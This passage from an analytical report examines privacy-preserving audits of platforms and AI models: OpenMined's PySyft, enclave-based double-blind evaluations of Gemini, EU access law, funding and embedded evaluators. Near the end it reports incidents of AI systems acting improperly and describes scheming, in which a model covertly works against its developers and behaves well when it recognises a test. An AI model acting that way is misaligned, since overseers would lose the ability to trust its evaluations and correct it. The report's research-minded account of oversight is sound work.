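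Beers and Toner write that future versions of OpenMined's system could stop owners from deleting a model's prediction logs before an audit. They don't say how, but one approach uses the fingerprints that enclaves already rely on. The platform would publish a fingerprint of each day's log that night, before it knew what an auditor might ask. The audit software would later recalculate the fingerprint and stop if the two differed.

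Privacy law complicates this, since users can ask a platform to erase their data, and erasing a single row changes the fingerprint of the whole file. The platform could instead fingerprint every row and then the list of row fingerprints. If it erased a row but kept its fingerprint, an auditor could count the erasures, and a sudden cluster of them would be suspicious. The auditor still couldn't use the fingerprints to detect rows that the platform never wrote.

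To find records missing from a platform's log, an auditor needs records from somewhere else, such as users who donate their own viewing histories. Suppose volunteers donate 1,000 rows of recommendations and the log lacks 1% of all rows. About ten of the donated rows should be missing from it. But if the platform adds noise with an epsilon of 0.1, the count of matching rows has a typical error of about 14, which hides the gap. The noise hides whether particular records are in the data, which is what this check tries to find out. With 100,000 donated rows, about 1,000 would be missing, and the noise would no longer matter.

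The platform must not see the donated list in advance, or it could restore exactly those rows. An enclave would solve this if the platform loaded its log first and the volunteers' records arrived afterwards.

Donated data may not represent a platform's users. In AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems*, Clément Henin, who studied how to explain algorithms, recommends anonymised data from users if researchers can assemble a representative sample. He warns against browser plug-ins because only people keen on auditing install them. This bias matters less when checking whether a platform's log is complete than when studying what typical users see, unless the log leaves out a particular kind of user.

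### Whether the model is the right one

Choosing which model to submit can distort a result even if the test is perfectly secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, which found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants and then published the top scorer. If the 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the top scorer would, on average, score about two points above its true level by luck alone.

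A double-blind evaluation makes this harder, because the evaluator has to approve each run and would know if the owner asked for 27. But the owner could still try many variants on its own tests and submit the best one.

The evaluator also needs to know that customers get the model it tested, but the published description of the Gemini trials includes no such check. A published fingerprint of the weights would help only if the owner also proved which weights its public service was running. The evaluator could compare answers from the enclave and the public service, but it would have to do so again after every update, and the public service may have filters around the model that the enclave lacks.

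Like an audit of a copy, the Gemini trials tested something separate from the service that customers use, so the two could drift apart.

### Who produced the evidence

Most of the evidence for the claim comes from people with a stake in the software. Wagh and colleagues call the four researchers in the platform audits "independent", but all four co-wrote the paper and list OpenMined as their affiliation. At least one had a tie to OpenMined during the project, since Jack Bandy co-wrote its guide to auditing other people's models, which appeared in June 2023, five months before the first phase ended. Dave Buckley is listed as an OpenMined author on the 2024 report by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues.

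The OpenMined affiliation on the paper does not necessarily mean a salary. The four researchers were outsiders to LinkedIn and Dailymotion, so the affiliation does not make their findings about industries and suggestive videos less credible. It matters more for their judgement that the software is practical, because OpenMined makes it. To their credit, they reported that the mock data had misled them.

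The 2026 report has a similar pattern. Only five of its 30 authors came from the evaluators, while half came from Google, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. William Isaac of Google had already worked with Trask on the 2020 paper that introduced structured transparency. In its announcement, OpenMined thanks Isaac, Miles Brundage and Helen Toner among the people who "stewarded" PySyft over the years. Isaac works for the owner, Brundage founded and heads the evaluator AVERI, and Toner co-wrote the best-known policy argument for the technology. OpenMined does not specify what each of them did.

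This is common in a small field, where few people understand both enclaves and AI evaluation. The participants also disclosed weaknesses that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as Google's role as verifier of its own enclave. But nobody with a reason to find fault has published an account, for example a security team that tried to break in or a company that considered PySyft and decided against it. The published summaries of the platform audits describe no query that an owner refused. The researchers may have asked only what they expected the platforms to approve, or the platforms may have been generous, and the summaries don't include enough information to tell which.

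### The case for starting with willing partners

The first trials took this form for good reason. GPAI had reviewed ways to study how recommendation systems affect users and concluded that the best were the methods companies use on themselves, which are available only inside those companies. A year of talks with several companies, often mediated by governments, led to one pilot. An owner has to install the server, prepare mock data and explain its columns. An unwilling company could do this slowly and badly, and a failed trial would then show little about the software.

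Early mistakes also do less damage when the partners are willing. If a researcher's query had exposed LinkedIn users' records in a court-ordered project, other companies would have had a strong argument against every later request. The 2024 participants avoided this risk by using public material.

This evidence can't be extended to companies that don't want an audit. Those that volunteer probably expect results they can accept, and the questions they approve are likely to be milder than a regulator's. A trial using a question the owner had first resisted would test the claim much better. It could still rely on cooperative engineers, as long as someone else chose the question.

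### What European law requires

Beers and Toner accept that the technology alone will not open up unwilling companies. They note that in every deployment so far the owner could approve or deny each research question, and they want legislation as a backstop. Evan Henshaw-Plath made a similar point to RNZ in 2022, adding that such regulation is complicated and easy to get wrong.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits refusal by requiring very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed managers, watched procedures and sometimes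 repeated them. These methods suit systems that change little from month to month, but recommendation systems change as people use them.

Solarova and colleagues found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They also warn that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they examine, and that platforms' own explanations can be wrong. An auditor who relied on wrong explanations would be checking the platform against incorrect information from the platform itself. In earlier research they cite, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

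These auditors could have used remote queries, since the detailed rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but nothing obliges them to. Solarova and colleagues propose a different method, in which auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows those users. It works without the owner's permission and could provide a check on the owner's logs, but it can't show what millions of real people saw. Small choices, such as the length of a session, can also change the result.

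Article 40 is closer to what the trials attempted. It entitles approved researchers to data from the same very large services, for research on risks to society in the EU and on what platforms do about them. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for LinkedIn is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The regulator, rather than the platform's owner, therefore decides whether the question deserves an answer.

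The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose, and the regulator decides. EU law therefore still recognises the objections that OpenMined considers obsolete, but treats them as reasons to change the form of access.

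A platform could offer remote queries as its alternative. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* suggests that the method could help companies comply with the Act. Researchers who need to read posts or label videos might object. If the regulator accepted the offer too readily, researchers would have less access, even though OpenMined designed the tool to widen it.

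The European Commission's detailed rules for Article 40 took effect on 29 October 2025, two years after the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits. Regulators decide how each researcher gets access. They can have the platform transfer the data or require the researcher to use a secure processing environment. EU law defines this broadly as an environment whose operator can supervise everything that happens to the data, including display, downloads and calculations. A Datasite appears to fit that definition, but many such environments let approved researchers look at the rows, which PySyft is built to prevent. The rules favour controlled access for sensitive data but don't require remote execution, differential privacy or enclaves.

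Penalties could also discourage platforms from supplying incomplete logs, since a company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, a regulator would first have to find out that something was missing.

The right does not apply to every platform in the trials. The Commission's first list of very large services, in April 2023, included LinkedIn but not Dailymotion.

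### The American proposal, safe harbours and AI models

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021, and Beers and Toner still described it as a proposal in 2025. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would vet projects, and social media companies would have to give the chosen researchers internal information. As in Europe, the company would not choose the question. Beers and Toner cite the bill as an example of legal backing for research that owners want to refuse, and do not suggest that it would require privacy software.

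They also support a legal safe harbour, which would protect auditors from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. This mainly helps people who test a public service without the company's permission, for example by asking a chatbot thousands of awkward questions. It doesn't give anyone a right to see logs or weights. Researchers who send approved code to a Datasite need it less if, as OpenMined argues, the arrangement frees them from liability. The two approaches still work well together, because a company that knows outsiders can legally collect their own evidence has less to gain from supplying a misleading log.

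In the EU, the strongest right of access to AI models belongs to a regulator. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can appoint independent experts to help. The Act allows access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, so an enclave is possible but not mandatory. The Act gives an organisation like AVERI no right to test a model on its own initiative. Elsewhere the terms are still under discussion. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and expert consultations with 39 people in all, including staff of the companies that would have to grant the access.

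## What has been adopted since

By early October 2026, no participant had publicly turned a trial into a regular service. Google DeepMind came closest, because a second evaluator later used its enclave arrangement. The table covers the organisations on both sides of the main trials.

| Organisation | Part in the trials | Later use reported by OpenMined |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Opened its log to four researchers, 2023 | None |
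| Dailymotion | Opened its log to the same researchers, 2023 | None |
| Anthropic | Rehearsed with public stand-ins, 2024 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Rehearsed with Anthropic, 2024 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Let AVERI and then Singapore's institute test a Gemini model, 2026 | None after those two tests |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Tested the Gemini model, 2026 | None |

### Why the silence matters more for some than for others

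LinkedIn and Dailymotion have had nearly three years to repeat their audits, but OpenMined's list of posts up to March 2026 includes no second audit at either platform. The list does cover a US research programme, official statistics and Reddit. In 2025 Wagh and colleagues still used the 2023 audits as their example of outsiders querying a company's real data. Another of their demonstrations combined six language models from hypothetical owners, none of whom had to share its model. The combination scored 87.5% on a standard knowledge test, against 84.8% for the best single model.

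OpenMined claims that the Gemini trials were the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. This is indirect evidence that Anthropic and the UK institute had not gone on to use PySyft with a confidential model and secret questions, since OpenMined had worked on the 2024 rehearsal and would probably have known. The two could have used other software, or not disclosed a later test.

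Google's silence means much less, because only six weeks had passed since its announcement. Isaac and colleagues called the work a pilot and hoped it would help the wider industry, but did not commit Google to another test. By early October, no further double-blind evaluation by Google or anyone else was publicly known.

OpenMined has good reason to announce repeat use, because it raises money from donors and wants more organisations to try the method. But PySyft is free, and its licence lets a company run it without telling anyone. In August 2026, OpenMined described its work with Anthropic, Google, Reddit and others as "real-world pilots and partnerships". It invited interested institutions to contact a named employee on Slack, which it also offered as the channel for early access after the 2023 audits, so new users still seem to start by talking to the developer.

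### The cost of a first agreement

Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck in double-blind evaluation. Wagh and colleagues write that, for data, the cost of negotiating a privacy-preserving agreement often exceeds the expected benefit. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their part in the 2026 trials, so a test that ran on one machine involved at least three departments.

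Much of this work happens once. Suppose the contract, security review and first code review take 400 hours of staff time, and each test then takes 20. One test would take 420 hours in total, while twenty would take 800, or 40 each. A company that stops after one trial has done nearly all the work of setting up a service but gets only one result. The company also does much of the work while most of the benefit goes to evaluators and the public, so it has little reason to continue unless customers or regulators value the results.

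Wagh and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of review by having a language model check each request against rules written by the owner. In their example, the rules admit requests only from a trusted organisation, block personal details in the output and require at least 100 participants. This approach would suit platform logs better than tests of valuable weights, where one wrong approval could be very expensive. The owner would still need to add noise and set a privacy budget, because checking requests one at a time doesn't show what several reveal together.

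### The Christchurch Call project after its first phase

When Ardern announced the project in 2022, Newshub's *Christchurch Call* (2022) reported that the technology, once tested and proven, would become more widely available and could serve other research on algorithms. The Paris Peace Forum later wrote, more vaguely, that participants "would like to" expand the project into a global research network in future phases. Its 2025 summary gives no budget, date or list of platforms for this network. OpenDP describes the technical report as completing phase 1, but none of OpenMined's posts up to March 2026 announces a phase 2, which appears never to have started.

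The project's sponsors had changed by then. In November 2023, the month the first phase ended, the Call's leaders endorsed setting up a more durable secretariat. In May 2024, the *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, reproduced by Scoop, announced that a new non-governmental body, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would coordinate the Call, funded by pledges from its members and philanthropic donors. New Zealand's taxpayer funding would stop on 30 June.

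Ardern's term as special envoy, which had included delivering the algorithms project, ended the same day. She became the Call's patron, with the role of encouraging dialogue among leaders and raising the Call's profile. The joint statement does not mention the algorithms project.

The technical report came out later still. OpenMined's list places its summary of the report between 31 October and 12 December 2024, about a year after the audits. By then Twitter's part had lapsed and New Zealand had stopped funding the Call, so anyone using the findings to argue for a second phase first had to find new sponsors.

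The Foundation's next technical partnership, with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), had a different aim. ROOST is a nonprofit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed to make free safety software, and it launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The Christchurch Call said the partnership would help smaller online services detect and remove terrorist content. It also planned ways to steer users away from such content, drawing on "trusted information sharing about algorithms".

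That phrase is the closest thing to a continuation of the 2022 project, but it describes a different activity. Companies that share information about their algorithms decide what to say, whereas at LinkedIn and Dailymotion outsiders wrote the queries. The announcement mentions neither OpenMined nor PySyft. The software spread to other fields, as Newshub's report had suggested it might, but the extremism research that governments had funded it for did not follow.

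### The agreement with the US government

On 27 March 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, announced an agreement with OpenMined to research ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems and was previously called the US AI Safety Institute, will do the government's share of the work. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives trade secrets, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality.

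The agreement is a cooperative research and development contract, a standard arrangement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, so the agreement gives OpenMined a government partner without replacing its grants. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors, and the findings are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices. NIST's announcement gives no end date and names no AI company or model. No results had appeared by early October.

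CAISI's interest goes beyond secret test questions. NIST writes that evaluations are increasingly meant to predict how AI performs in real use, and that researchers struggle to get the sensitive data this requires. It gives the example of studying how AI affects workers and productivity.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI assistant helps accountants finish their work sooner. The accounting firm has records of when each task began and ended, and the AI company has logs of how staff used the assistant. Neither wants to give its records to the other or to the government. The researcher could send a program to each, or have both load their records into an enclave that matches them and returns an average. Such a study would be closer to the LinkedIn audit than to the Gemini trials, and would extend that audit's method to questions that need data from two owners.

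If CAISI turned the method into a published standard, the legal and security work might become cheaper for everyone, because a company's lawyers could approve a known procedure instead of a new one. Companies would not have to follow a voluntary standard.

### Medical AI

MedPerf, the MLCommons platform for testing medical AI in hospitals, has been in use for longer. It dates from at least 2023, and its users were still extending it in 2026. It does not need PySyft. In its original form, MedPerf sends the AI model to the hospital, where it runs on patient data and produces scores.

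This protects patients but gives the hospital a copy of the model, which AI companies want to avoid. Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 Google Cloud post on brain tumour research that describes evaluating encrypted imaging models inside an enclave to prevent this. Rene Kolga of Google, who co-wrote the post, and Alexandros Karargyris of MLCommons, first author of the 2023 paper on MedPerf, also co-wrote the report on the Gemini trials.

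Some features of medical imaging explain why a shared platform could last there. Many hospitals want to ask nearly the same question, such as how closely a model's outline of a tumour matches a radiologist's. One program can serve them all, so each new hospital has little new code to review. Developers also benefit, since evidence that a model works on patients in several hospitals helps them sell it. A safety test of a language model usually brings its owner less direct benefit, and evaluators agree less about what to measure.

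### Who pays for PySyft

OpenMined's largest known grant for this work came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The grant was $10,943,400 over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. It was for work on using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models, and it followed earlier support in September 2023. The grant is about seven times the planned cost of the Christchurch Call project's first phase.

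The grant's purpose may help explain why the enclave work advanced while the platform audits stopped. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and the description does not cover social media.

The grant notice has no date. If Open Philanthropy recommended the grant before it became Coefficient Giving, the two years will end by late 2027 and may already have ended. The grant comes to about $5.5 million a year. At an assumed $200,000 per person, including overheads, that would pay for about 27 people, close to the 28 OpenMined authors on the report of the 2024 trial. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's "multi-year commitment" with taking the work from early prototypes to the Gemini trials. It also asks readers for donations, but does not mention owners or evaluators paying for the service.

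PySyft's code would survive if the grants stopped, because it is open source and has had more than 400 contributors. But keeping it safe enough for a company's weights takes continuing work. Somebody has to repair flaws such as the one in GitLab's 2026 advisory and assess new PyTorch functions before they join the permitted list. Chip makers also release new firmware, which changes the fingerprints that evaluators check. Volunteers can do this work, but a company's security team will want to know who is responsible when something fails suddenly.

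Reliance on one nonprofit also affects completed trials. An evaluator who wanted to repeat the Gemini test in 2028 and compare results would need a working version of the same software and people who knew how the parties had configured it.

Commercial firms may take over part of the work. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside enclaves, released an open standard in September 2026 for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own computers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves it meets conditions the developer has signed. A program called a key broker holds the decryption key and checks signed reports from the processors before releasing it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

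This addresses a case the Gemini trials avoided, in which valuable weights leave their owner's premises. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. Outsiders could not make this kind of check on the operating system in the Gemini trials.

However, the standard was only a preview for developers. All 91 checks in its public test suite use invented evidence and leave out the graphics processor's cryptography, so passing them shows only that the program's logic works. The standard also cannot detect when a signing key has been stolen from a chip.

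Developers have a commercial reason to pay for this kind of protection, because it lets them sell models to customers who insist on running them on their own hardware. There is less commercial reason to pay for the evaluator's side of PySyft, which includes hidden questions, two-party approval and checks on redacted code, so that part is more likely to keep needing grants.

### Embedded evaluators

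In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of that month's debate about slowing AI development, took a different approach from the trials and pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this as a pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's to training, evaluation and deployment. NPR reported that later that month executives of both companies, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

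The pledges followed a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. An enclave test of the 2026 type would be a poor way to investigate such an incident, because it sends prepared prompts to one model and collects the text it produces. An investigator needs to read the system's logs, ask engineers which safeguards were on and follow up anything unusual. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluations widen from a model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents. An embedded evaluator at least sees the system as the company runs it.

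Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, is mainly concerned with scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognised a test, so evidence from its training or its work inside the company would be more informative than further test answers. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish their findings. AVERI, by contrast, gave its findings on Gemini to Google in confidence.

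The embedded route closely resembles the older on-site visit. It brings back the copy problem, so the company has to vet evaluators and put them under contract. That limits how many evaluators there are and lets the company influence who is chosen. People who work beside a company's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise it. NPR describes potential conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess.

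Giving evaluators an office inside the company does not keep their test questions secret, because the company could record whatever they typed into its ordinary system. An enclave solves that problem and lets evaluators work remotely. Singapore's institute could test Gemini without Google trusting its staff with the weights, and the same arrangement could work for evaluators whom a company would never allow into its offices.

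Both routes depend on how the company carries them out. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also questions whether the promised access will produce useful results. Companies can also withdraw from either arrangement where no law requires them to take part.

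Embedded evaluators and enclaves could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In the Gemini trials, nobody outside Google inspected part of the code that handled AVERI's prompts, and the published procedure did not establish that the weights in the enclave belonged to the model on sale. An embedded evaluator could read that code under a confidentiality agreement and check that the weights in the enclave and the public service have the same fingerprint. A second evaluator, outside the company, could then send in questions that neither the company nor the embedded evaluator saw. Anthropic has rehearsed the enclave method and promised to host embedded evaluators, so it has some experience to build on if it wants to combine the two.
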